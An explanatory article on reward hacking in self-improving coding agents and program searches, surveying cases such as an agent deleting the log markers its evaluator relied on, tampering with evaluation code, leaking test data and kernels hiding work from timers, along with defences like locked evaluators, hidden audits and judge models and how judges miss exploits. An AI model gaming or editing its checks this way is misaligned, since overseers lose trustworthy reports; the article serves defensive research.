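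In the benchmark runs, the agents never saw SWE-bench's private tests while working on a task, but o1 did when it diagnosed their failures, so its proposals could have carried details of the tests into the next agent's code. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to avoid fixes for particular issues, inspected the logs and edits by hand, and found no hard-coded answers. They also released logs, so outsiders can check for leaks. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which reanalysed them, the logs cover six benchmark runs. They do not include the hallucination run, so outsiders cannot use them to count how often agents removed the markers.

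### Why review is not enough

The team could find the exploit because the archive records every agent's parent and every edit. Node 114 was only two edits from the starting agent, and the second edit shows the deleted marker lines. Sakana AI says this record made the exploit easy to detect, but that preventing such attempts needs more work.

Review happens after the evaluator has given the exploit a high score. In this run, automatic selection of the best agent would have chosen node 114 over node 96. Descendants can inherit an exploit before anyone reads the edit that introduced it, although a 2026 experiment found that exploits declined along one self-improving lineage. A reviewer also has to understand what each deleted line did. Node 114's edit looks like routine maintenance to anyone who doesn't know that the evaluator depends on the markers. If each of 150 edits takes ten minutes to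 read, the review takes 25 hours.

Review by a language model would be faster. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites a benchmark called EvilGenie, in which a judge model detected reward hacking on coding tasks very well and held-out tests added little. But a judge that caught 95% of exploits would still let one in twenty become a parent.

Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the detection functions from the agents during self-modification, and they report that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible. This is plausible, since an agent that can read a check can see what would satisfy it. But they describe only one run of 150 rounds and don't say how many exploits they found or how many runs had visible functions. Their observation from development therefore doesn't show how much hiding the functions helps. Node 114 got its perfect score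 even though the functions were hidden, because the markers were in code it could edit.

### Separating the agent from its score

An exploit like node 114's becomes much harder if the agent cannot change the scoring code or the evidence that the code reads. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems could include a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

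- **Keep the scoring code and logs outside the agent's writable files.** A separate process runs the agent's tool calls and records them. The agent may keep another log for its own use and format it however it likes, but the evaluator ignores that log.
- **Hide the checks.** The agent should not be able to read the detection functions or the test answers. The same applies to any model that writes its instructions, because a proposal can pass the information on. If the diagnosing model needs detailed feedback, some tasks can supply it while others serve only to decide whether to accept a change.
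- **Recompute the score from an untouched copy.** After the agent finishes, the evaluator moves its output to a clean environment and runs the original scoring code there. It ignores any score that the agent's own files report.

Each measure misses some exploits that another can prevent. A clean copy of the marker check would still have given node 114 full marks, because the check read a log that came from the agent. A protected log would not help if the agent could rewrite the function that turns the log into a score. Some later systems include hidden tests in the loop. AIDE², for example, accepts a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

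Researchers should list exactly which files the agent could change when they report results. Zhang and colleagues limit self-modification to the agent's own code in their main text, but their ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses", so it is unclear whether the agent could change those too.

### Four levels of access

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) tested some of these protections separately. Its benchmark gives an agent a folder with a training program, an evaluation program and data, and asks it to improve a machine-learning model. The three tasks are to predict credit risk, recognise images and classify the sentiment of sentences. An agent can cheat by changing the evaluation program (tampering) or by letting the training program read the test data (leakage).

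The benchmark has four access regimes. In *mutable*, the agent can edit the evaluation program, and its training program can open the test files. In *evalhashlock*, the agent can still edit the evaluation program, but a clean external copy computes the score. In *train_deny*, the training program cannot open the test files. *Full_locked* combines the two protections. For each regime and language model, scripted attacks tried both exploits in 120 episodes, and two kinds of ordinary agent, which were not told to cheat, worked through 240 episodes.

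| Regime | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents' episodes with a successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| evalhashlock | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| train_deny | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| full_locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results were the same for both language models. The scripted attacks confirm that neither protection can replace the other. They don't show that full_locked is secure in general, since they covered only the two exploits it was built to stop. The monitoring runs inside the Python process, so it can miss a file that the agent reads through another program. A stricter version would enforce the file access rules through the operating system.

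The ordinary agents attempted tampering in half of the episodes. The logs contain no attempts at leakage or any other exploit. The 50% figure pools two types of agent, so it could mean that both tampered half the time or that one always did and the other never did. Any edit to the evaluation program or to how it reported the score counted as an attempt, so the figure is weak evidence of intent. The models were small and old, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion, and more capable agents may behave differently.

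A mismatch between the reported score and the reference score does not prove tampering. Under *mutable*, the scores disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other, even though the agent had changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen label a mismatch inconclusive unless they also find an edited evaluator or access to test files.

For ordinary agents, locking the evaluator raised the median running time by about 25% to 31%. A search with a fixed time budget would therefore test 20% to 24% fewer candidates. When the agent made no edits, full_locked added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to extra evaluations and checks when agents are actively changing code. The slowdown seems reasonable when the alternative is a search in which half the scores may come from edited evaluators.

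### Agents that write their own tests

Some developers deliberately let an agent change its tests, perhaps because they have none for a new task or because the agent already passes the ones they have. In *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), Alex Iacob of the University of Cambridge argues that a fixed test eventually limits an agent's progress, because the agent can't improve beyond what the test can measure. But an agent that writes its own tests can raise its score by making them easier, or can build the same mistake into both the program and the test.

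Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, call the resulting mismatch the verifier-deployment gap. They had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the playing program and its tests. The researchers then measured how well the final program played under conditions the model never saw, such as a game that sometimes repeats the previous action.

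All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. On Pong, for instance, GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score but lost every point, for a result of −21. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that scored only 0.3 points below random play, which scores −20.7. Still, a program that plays no better than random should not get top marks on a useful test.

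Agents need not cheat for this to happen. Suppose an agent's tests pass after 95% of harmless changes and after 90% of harmful ones. Accepting every change that passes would wrongly reject 5% of the harmless changes and accept 90% of the harmful ones. More generally, if α is the rate of wrong rejections and β the rate of wrong acceptances, Guo and colleagues show that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

Here TV is the most that the probability of any observable result can differ between a harmless change and a harmful one. In the example, it is 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95 however the agent interprets its tests. To lower that sum, the agent needs evidence that better distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

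Their remedy, SEAL, lets the agent keep its own tests but adds a hidden audit, which runs the current program and the new one on games that the agent can't choose or inspect. If the current program scores b, SEAL accepts the new one when its score c satisfies

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|),

where δ and ρ set how large a drop it tolerates. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests.

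The main comparison used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. These are the final scores, averaged over three runs:

| Model | No gate | Gate based on the agent's own tests | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
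| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL beat the ungated search for every model. For four of the six models, two other internal rules gave lower scores than no gate at all. One let the agent strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and the other required the program to beat a trivial opponent. An agent can add strict tests of the wrong thing, or beat a trivial opponent while losing skills it had already acquired.

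In a smaller comparison with four models and an equal number of proposed changes, the averages were 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with the agent's own tests as the gate, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the improvement came with a gate that also keeps the old program after a rejection, and the hidden audit added only 1.5 points. The audit's contribution is therefore less certain than the larger table suggests.

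The last column of that table is better evidence on secrecy than the Darwin Gödel Machine's unquantified observation. Revealing the audit scores lowered the result for five of the six models and raised it for none. However, Doubao accounts for about 60% of the total difference, and its three runs with SEAL varied widely. The experiment revealed only scores, and an agent that could read the audit's code might do more damage.

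Such a gate can still let performance decline gradually. If ρ is 0.1 and δ is small, SEAL may accept a 10% drop, and the weaker program then becomes the standard for the next round. Ten such drops would reduce a score of 14 to about 4.9 without any rejections. Comparing each new program with the best one so far would prevent this. The audit can also be wrong because it samples only some games. In one run, it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its score in the separate final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

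When an agent writes a test for a new task, someone has to check that the test works. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating such tests, points out that the attempts they will score don't exist yet. Deliberately bad answers, like those in the copying example, can partly fill this gap if a person or a separate system supplies them, since the agent that wrote the test would probably overlook the same flaws again.

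*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system from the Cambridge team that improves agents and evaluators together, but checks each new evaluator against independent correct answers before using it. The Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) adds that the evaluator stays frozen while it scores an agent. These measures keep an agent from approving its own evaluator, provided it cannot edit the correct answers. Scores from before and after a change of evaluator are not directly comparable, so anyone measuring long-term progress would have to run the old and new agents through the same evaluator.

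## Screening candidates while the search runs

Even a hardened evaluator will probably pass some exploits, which the search then uses as parents for new programs. Reviewing candidates during the run can stop this early. If reviewers wait until the end, they may find that much of the archive descends from an exploit, and they must then separate out the legitimate programs or run the search again.

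### What a late check costs

Oved and colleagues checked their transaction-scheduling programs only after the searches had finished. In three of the 120 runs, all the top programs in the archive skipped most of the transactions, so the team discarded those runs. At roughly 33,000 tokens per candidate and 200 candidates per run, the discarded runs had used about 20 million tokens.

The exploit also distorted the main result. With equal token budgets, one search method appeared to find schedules 5.06 times as good as the best of many programs that the model wrote independently. After the check, the ratio was 1.02.

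The team went through each run in order and reran a candidate only if it would have beaten the best one that had already passed, which meant about six reruns instead of 200. If 200 scores arrive in random order, the expected number of new records is also about six (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9), and for 1,000 scores it is only 7.5. A search that improves steadily sets more records, but usually few enough to check them all while it runs.

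Checking only programs that set a new record protects the reported result better than it protects the archive, because an exploit in second place can still become a parent of new programs. Rerunning a program can repeat the error. In a task on copying data between clouds, some programs supplied false prices, which the simulator used to calculate the cost. A rerun gave the same false cost, and only comparing the prices with those in the original task revealed the problem.

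### From a suspicious score to a restart

When a score looks wrong, the following steps limit the damage:

1. Pause the search when a score jumps, or when it passes a limit that no valid answer can beat.
2. Compare the candidate with its parent and find the change that raised the score. Then check the parent in the same way, going back along the lineage to the first candidate that uses the flaw.
3. Quarantine that candidate and all its descendants, so that the search can't choose them as parents or show them to the model. Include any candidate whose prompt contained a quarantined program, since the model may have copied the exploit from an example.
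4. Repair the evaluator, and confirm that it rejects the exploit and still accepts honest programs.
5. Rescore the archive, the quarantined candidates and the logged candidates that had dropped out. Release those that pass.
6. Restart from the rescored archive, and reset the best score and anything else the search had calculated from the old scores.

In the sorting example, candidate D scored 4,000 when the previous best was 20, which should trigger a review. D returned an empty list, but its parent C already returned only one number, so the quarantine has to start at C. After generation 3, the quarantine covers C, D, F and G. G sorts correctly, so it can return to the archive with its score of 10, but it would have been lost if all of C's descendants had been deleted.

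If the repair only adds a check, no score can rise, so rescoring can work down from the highest old score and stop early. F, D and C fall to zero, while E, B and G keep their scores of 16, 10 and 10 and fill the three places in the archive. Candidate A's old score was 1, so it can't displace them and doesn't need to be rerun. A repair to the timing code requires more reruns because it can raise or lower any score.

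*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels. If a kernel's speedup is more than 3 times, or more than twice the previous best, the training program measures it again on another GPU of the same type and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches timing noise, but a kernel that runs work outside what the timer measures will look just as fast on the second GPU. Early in training, 82 of 250 kernels used extra streams to do this. A separate model therefore reads the code after any large leap in reward, with the three most similar cases from a database of past exploits in its prompt.

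A threshold that suits speedups may be useless for other scores. When the cache search described earlier found a policy that kept every token, the score rose by only 5%, but it now equalled the score of a full cache, which was a better warning. A jump is also hard to recognise in the first rounds, when there are few earlier scores for comparison. The search behind the 5.06 ratio found its exploit early, so it makes sense to read every program that sets a new record at the start of a run.

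### Vesper reviews every candidate

A search can also review every candidate, whatever its score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program search from NEC in which coding agents write the candidates. After a candidate passes evaluation, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars candidates judged to be exploits from becoming parents.

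The team tested this on packing 26 circles into a square, with 40 million tokens per run and two runs per setting. In some settings, the agents could also search a database of everything tried so far in the run. The reviewing agent always used the cheaper of the two models, gpt-5.1-codex-mini.

| Model writing the candidates | Database | Review | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
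| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

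Without review, the stronger model's searches recorded best scores above ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues removed all scores above 3 before reporting the best one, which is safe because the circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square. If πΣr² ≤ 1, then

(Σr)² ≤ 26 Σr² ≤ 26/π,

so the radii can add up to at most about 2.88.

With the impossible scores excluded, the stronger model's searches without review did as well as those with review in one setting and better in the other. The paper's statement that review improved this model's results is true only if those scores are included. The exploits evidently didn't stop the search from finding good packings, perhaps because Vesper divides its archive into islands.

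According to the table, review reduced the number of candidates by about a quarter for the stronger model and by 3% to 8% for the cheaper one. Ishibashi and colleagues blame this overhead for the cheaper model's lower scores with review, but chance seems a likelier explanation, since that model lost so few candidates and each setting had only two runs.

They also conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. They tested only two models on one task, and they do not report checking the flags by hand. The flagged share was twice as high when agents could read the database, which may mean that exploits spread through it.

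A one-line filter worked as well as the reviewing agent here because scores on this task have a known upper limit, and the exploits far exceeded it. An exploit that scored 2.7 would have passed the filter. Review is probably more useful on tasks without such a limit, but this experiment can't show how much.

Other teams reduce the cost by giving the judge less to read. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a first step that searches an agent's work for suspicious patterns, such as download commands, and sends any matches to a judge model. In the training process described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge reads only submissions that pass the tests. The developers also look for similar submissions with different grades, which can reveal a fault in the evaluator without anyone recognising an exploit.

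### Judges, held-out tests and file changes compared

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting exploits. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with a test script and most of the test cases. An agent could read or edit these files, so it could easily copy the expected answers into its program or change the tests. To detect exploits, the researchers kept up to ten test cases per problem hidden, checked the test files for changes, and had judge models read the final programs. People then reviewed the flagged programs.

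| Detector | Exploits found | False alarms | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge (308 programs) | 10 of 12 | 3 | Both misses were on a problem with a wrong test case |
| Held-out tests (462 programs) | 7, plus 3 dubious shortcuts | 4 | Some shortcuts passed the hidden tests too |
| File changes (462 programs) | 1 | 5 or 6 | Can't see answers copied into the program |

The false alarms from held-out tests were programs that contained no exploit but were too slow or missed an unusual case. The false alarms from file changes all came from Gemini, which sometimes deleted the test script after solving the problem. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests add little.

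The evidence for this is thin. A problem counts as ambiguous if its tests reject valid answers or contradict its description. Most of the 12 exploits were on ambiguous problems, and the reported percentages imply only about four on the other 145 problems. A judge that catches four out of four could still have a true miss rate of up to about 50%, with 95% confidence. The 12 also include only exploits that some detector flagged and a person confirmed, so any that all the detectors missed are not counted.

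Contest problems are probably also easier to judge, as the team points out. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered tests so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Its judge models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short contest problems but only 42% to 50% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well models detect exploits in 517 invented logs of agents at work, about half of which contained exploits. The best model scored 45% when it read one log at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The 63% is a macro F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and averages the result over honest and exploiting logs, though the paper sometimes describes it as the share of exploits caught. A coin flip would score about 50% on an evenly divided set, so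 the model seems to have learned very little from a single log. The gain from comparison suggests that a judge may do better if it also sees the candidate's parent and siblings.

Optimisation tasks change how useful all three detectors are. A judge of contest programs only has to decide whether the code solves a known problem, but in a search for faster kernels the judge has to decide whether an unusual shortcut is legitimate, since it may be exactly what the designers want. If held-out tests use the same timer as the search, they can't catch a kernel that falsifies its timing. Detecting file changes should be unnecessary if candidates can't reach the evaluator, though it can confirm that edits stayed within the permitted region, a limit that Cheng and colleagues recommend enforcing.

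### Two detectors for optimisation tasks

GSO is a benchmark that asks models to speed up real software. A model's patch succeeds if the program still works correctly and achieves at least 95% of the speedup that an expert achieved. In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) added HackDetector, which reviews patches in three steps:

1. It collects the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric that separates real improvements from exploits.
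2. It asks GPT-5 several times, independently, whether the patch is an exploit.
3. It takes the majority verdict, and reports the share of votes for that verdict as its confidence.

HackDetector flagged 30% of the models' attempts on average. In 18% of all attempts, it flagged a patch that had passed the correctness tests. Some of these patches stored earlier results, and others deleted features to save time. A stricter speed requirement excluded many of them, because crude exploits rarely matched the expert's speedup.

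These rates count suspected exploits, and Shetty and Jain do not give the detector's miss or false-alarm rate. They tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which helps reduce false alarms but can't reveal exploits it missed.

Voting helps only if the errors are independent. If each of five votes independently had a 20% chance of missing an exploit, a majority would miss it about 6% of the time. But the votes come from the same model reading the same material, so a misunderstanding will tend to affect all of them. Most searches also lack an expert's solution to compare with. The parent program is the obvious substitute, but it won't help if it already contains the exploit.

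Lange and colleagues, the AI CUDA Engineer team, used language models to screen kernels before running them on a GPU. One model looked for compilation errors, another for faulty memory access and a third for numerical errors, with accuracies of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.73. The team had tuned each model's prompt on a set of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, and reports that the prompts also worked on about 20 new ones. The accuracies are rough because the sets were so small. For an accuracy of 0.73 on 30 kernels, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.54 to 0.88, and guessing would give 0.5.

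The screening saved GPU time and raised the share of valid forward kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. But these models check for ordinary errors rather than exploits. The constant-returning softmax kernel compiled, used memory safely and gave the right answer, so it would probably have passed all three. They might catch a kernel that returns leftover memory, because failing to write the output is also an ordinary error.

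### What a judge does to 1,000 candidates

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 20 (2%) exploit the evaluator and 980 do not. Gabor and colleagues measured a 1% false-alarm rate and a 16.7% miss rate for GPT-5 across all their problems. They also cite METR's figures from a more complex setting, where the miss rate was the same but the false-alarm rate was 4.6%. The last row of the table combines METR's false-alarm rate with the miss rate implied by the best result that *ImpossibleBench* reports on SWE-bench tasks.

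| Judge | Exploits caught | Exploits missed | Honest programs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, 16.7% misses | 16.7 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 63% |
| 4.6% false alarms, 16.7% misses | 16.7 | 3.3 | 45.1 | 27% |
| 4.6% false alarms, 50% misses | 10 | 10 | 45.1 | 18% |

The first judge reduces the share of exploits among the surviving candidates from 2% to about 0.3%. That would be a good result in most uses, but in a program search the three remaining exploits may outscore every legitimate candidate and become the preferred parents. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 exploits gets through is 97%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.3%.

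Two judges with the first judge's error rates would still let at least one exploit through 43% of the time, even if their errors were independent and the search barred any candidate that either flagged. A judge therefore can't replace the check on record scores, though it can make an exploit less likely to reach that check.

Losing ten legitimate programs out of 980 matters little if they are a random selection. But a judge may well be most likely to flag unusual programs with very high scores, and those could include the best candidate in the run. A person should therefore read the flagged candidates, or at least the high-scoring ones. At ten minutes each, reading the 27 flagged candidates in the first row would take about four and a half hours, and reading the 62 in the second would take about ten.

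### When the search optimises against the judge

The main objection to using a judge during the search is that the judge becomes part of what the search optimises. Candidates survive if they score well and pass the judge, so the search selects for exploits the judge misses. If an exploit has a one-in-six chance of passing each time the search reinvents it, ten attempts give an 84% chance that at least one gets through.

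In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small programming task in each of 12 rounds, and the best two seeded the next round. Half of each solution's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which graded quality and was not specifically looking for exploits. Hidden tests showed whether the solutions were correct.

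One task was to merge intervals that touch or overlap. In the two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates scored at least 0.8 but failed the held-out tests because they also merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge identified the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. Held-out tests added little in *EvilGenie*, but here they were essential for catching the error.

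The gap is only partly evidence that the search optimised against the judge, because it appeared in the first round, before selection could have had much effect. The two models probably misread the task in the same way. When Gozel asked the judge to solve the task itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in all three, and when it served as the judge, only 4 of 96 candidates scored well but were wrong.

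One defence is to make the judge write its own answer before it sees the candidate, and accept only candidates that match. On the interval task, this reduced the number of wrong but high-scoring candidates to zero in both runs. On a task about parsing durations, it raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own answer to that task was wrong, and one run ended with candidates exactly as correct as that answer. The study covers four small tasks, two of which showed no effect. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

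Most program searches have no single right answer for the judge to match. The nearest equivalent to matching one would be for the judge to list the conditions for a valid answer before reading the candidate. Gozel did not test this, but the experiment supports testing a judge on the task before relying on it. For exploit detection, the test would be to give the judge known exploits and legitimate programs and count its errors.

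How the search uses the judge's verdict also matters. In Gozel's experiment, the judge supplied half the score, so a candidate could raise its score by getting a better rating from the judge. Vesper's reviewer can only reject candidates, so passing its review doesn't raise a candidate's score. As with other hidden checks, the search should withhold the judge's reasons from the model that writes the candidates.

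The pressure to evade a judge is probably stronger when its verdicts train a model. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), for example, describes training in which a judge reads each program before it runs, and flagged programs get a reward of −0.5. Such training could teach a model to write exploits that the judge overlooks. In an ordinary program search, the model does not change, so exploits that get past the judge can spread only through the archive and the prompts.

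A separate reviewer can examine the final candidates without influencing the search, as in NVIDIA's 2026 review of Sakana AI's archive. During the run, the safest use of a judge is to find flaws that the developers then fix in the evaluator. *CUDA-L1* reports that changing the prompt was not enough to stop kernels from running untimed work on extra streams, so the developers made the timer wait for every stream to finish. After such a fix, the exploit no longer raises a candidate's score, even if the judge misses it.

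## Measuring how much of a gain is real

Even with a sound evaluator and careful reviewers, a search can overstate the gain. It selects the candidate with the highest score, so it favors candidates whose scores were raised by luck or by anything else that didn't improve the program. To find out how much of the gain is real, researchers score the winner again on a held-out test.

### The gap and its causes

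Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, define the gap for a program c as

Δ(c) = s_visible(c) − s_held-out(c),

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. Measuring an improvement also requires both scores for the starting program. Suppose the starting program passes 60% of the visible tests and 58% of the held-out ones, and the winner passes 80% and 70%. The search reports a gain of 20 points, but the held-out gain is 12. The overstatement of 8 points is the winner's gap of 10 minus the starting program's gap of 2.

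A gap can have several causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | A kernel does its work outside the timed interval | Read the code, repair the evaluator and rescore |
| Fitting to the tests | A kernel is fast only at the sizes the search measured | Run new tests of the same kind and difficulty |
| Incomplete work | A database handles each command alone but not two together | Test each missing requirement separately |
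| Chance | The machine happened to be quiet during one timing | Measure again |

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) looked for the causes case by case. Three language models wrote kernels for Apple GPUs on 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. Each search kept one kernel and replaced it only when a new version scored higher. Gallego then ran each final kernel on a configuration the search had not measured, such as a new input size. On the configurations used in the search, 53 final kernels were at least 5% faster than their starting kernels. On the new configuration, 16 of those 53 either missed the 5% threshold or gave wrong answers.

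Nine of the 16 kernels were tuned only to the measured configurations. One of these ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible tests but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one, because it had a special code path for a setting that all the visible tests shared. Two kernels gave wrong answers in code that the visible tests never ran, and three used a strategy that suited only the visible data. The remaining two were sound improvements but showed no gain because the starting kernel already ran close to the hardware limit on the held-out configuration.

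A held-out test works only if the search has no information about it. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four kernels passed with code written specially for that configuration. When he removed the information and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared. In one case, the held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting kernel.

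The gap can also differ between searches on the same problem. On the contest problem where ShinkaEvolve's private rating fell, Pelleriti and colleagues found that OpenEvolve's rose by 1,606 points.

### How chance inflates the winner's score

Suppose a search times 1,000 candidates that are all equally fast, and the timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3%. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winner will appear about

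3.24 × 3% ≈ 9.7%

faster than the rest. If the researchers time it again, the new error is as likely to be slow as fast, and on average the whole advantage disappears.

Usually the candidates do differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the true speeds have a standard deviation of s and the errors e, the real share of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is

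s² / (s² + e²).

With s at 1% and e at 3%, the candidate that measures fastest out of 1,000 appears about 10.2% faster than average but is only about 1.0% faster. With both at 3%, it appears 13.7% faster, and half of that gain is real.

Remeasuring the winner corrects its score, but a better candidate may have lost through bad luck, so it makes sense to retime the top ten or so and choose among them. If timing noise has a standard deviation of 3%, the best of ten equally fast candidates will still appear about 4.6% faster than it is, on average, because the largest of ten normal draws averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The researchers should use one set of timings to choose the winner and another to report its speed.

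These figures assume independent errors. When candidates share an error, for instance because they face the same unrepresentative tests, their scores shift together, so chance differences between them are smaller. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected lead shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The correlation can be hard to estimate. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) gives estimates of 0.46 and 0.92 for one family of language models, depending on how the calculation resamples the test questions. In the timing example, these values would reduce the 9.7% to 7.1% or 2.7%.

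A small test set has the same effect as a noisy timer. For a program that passes 70% of all possible tests, the standard error of its measured pass rate is 11.5 percentage points with 16 tests and 2.9 with 256. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics, keeping a rewrite if it scored higher. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

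A lucky score can also affect the rest of the search, because better programs may fail to beat it, and it stays in place if the archive never remeasures its candidates. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this. But in the one setting where they drew new test items in every generation, the final gain did not improve, so they did not show that lucky scores made the search miss real improvements.

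Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed, on average, the bias in the reported gain. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, so a held-out gain of 5 points on a test that small might not be real.

Researchers can easily mistake random variation in scores for overfitting to the tests. Earlier work reported that AI research agents overfit during long searches. *AIRA2* (2026), a paper from Meta, removed parts of such an agent one at a time and attributed the reported overfitting to noisy evaluation rather than memorisation of the data. If so, reducing that noise would have helped the agents more than hiding the tests.

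### Kernels that are faster alone but not in training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) is an earlier study by the *SpecBench* team at Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents. It compares visible and held-out gains in two settings. In one, on 43 KernelBench tasks, an agent rewrote a kernel for 100 steps and saw how fast each version ran by itself. The researchers then used the final kernel to train a complete model and measured the training speed. They counted a run as reward hacking if the kernel was faster by itself but training failed or was no faster.

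The other setting used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, and the researchers rescored its program on the full hidden set. In both settings, they tested three language models and ran each task three times for each combination of model and agent version.

In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones, the visible score improved but the held-out score did not. These figures appear to pool all versions of the agent. The plain version's rate ranged from 70.5% to 84.0% on KernelBench, depending on the language model, and from 33.3% to 55.7% on ALE-Bench.

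The reward-hacking rate for KernelBench probably includes many legitimate kernels. If a kernel takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only 0.5% faster. If measured training speed varies by 1% from run to run, about 31% of such kernels would appear to give no speedup, and the researchers would count them as reward hacking.

Another possible cause is that kernels are incomplete because they lack the backward pass, which training needs but KernelBench does not test. Such a kernel may pass the visible test and still break training. The study also reports real exploits, such as changing a global precision setting, but does not break down the 73.8% by cause.

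The researchers also report that the gap grew during the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. They suggest that early steps find most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly find exploits. This is plausible, but the gap would also grow if the mix of real and false gains stayed the same. If three quarters of visible gains were always false, the share of tasks with a false gain would still rise from 26% to 58%, because the share with any visible gain rose from 35% to 77%.

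It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The abstract calls them the percentage of reward hacking, while the main text describes the difference between the success rates on the visible and held-out tests. Every run lasted 100 steps, so if the percentages measured the same thing as the overall rate on KernelBench, the value after 100 steps should be close to 73.8%.

The researchers then tested a form of self-critique that they call retrospection. The model reviewed the search history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the review flagged an exploit, later prompts included the warning. Three versions of the agent ran this review with a fixed probability after each step, and a fourth ran it after every new best score.

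| When the model reviewed its work | Hacking rate on KernelBench | Hacking rate on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

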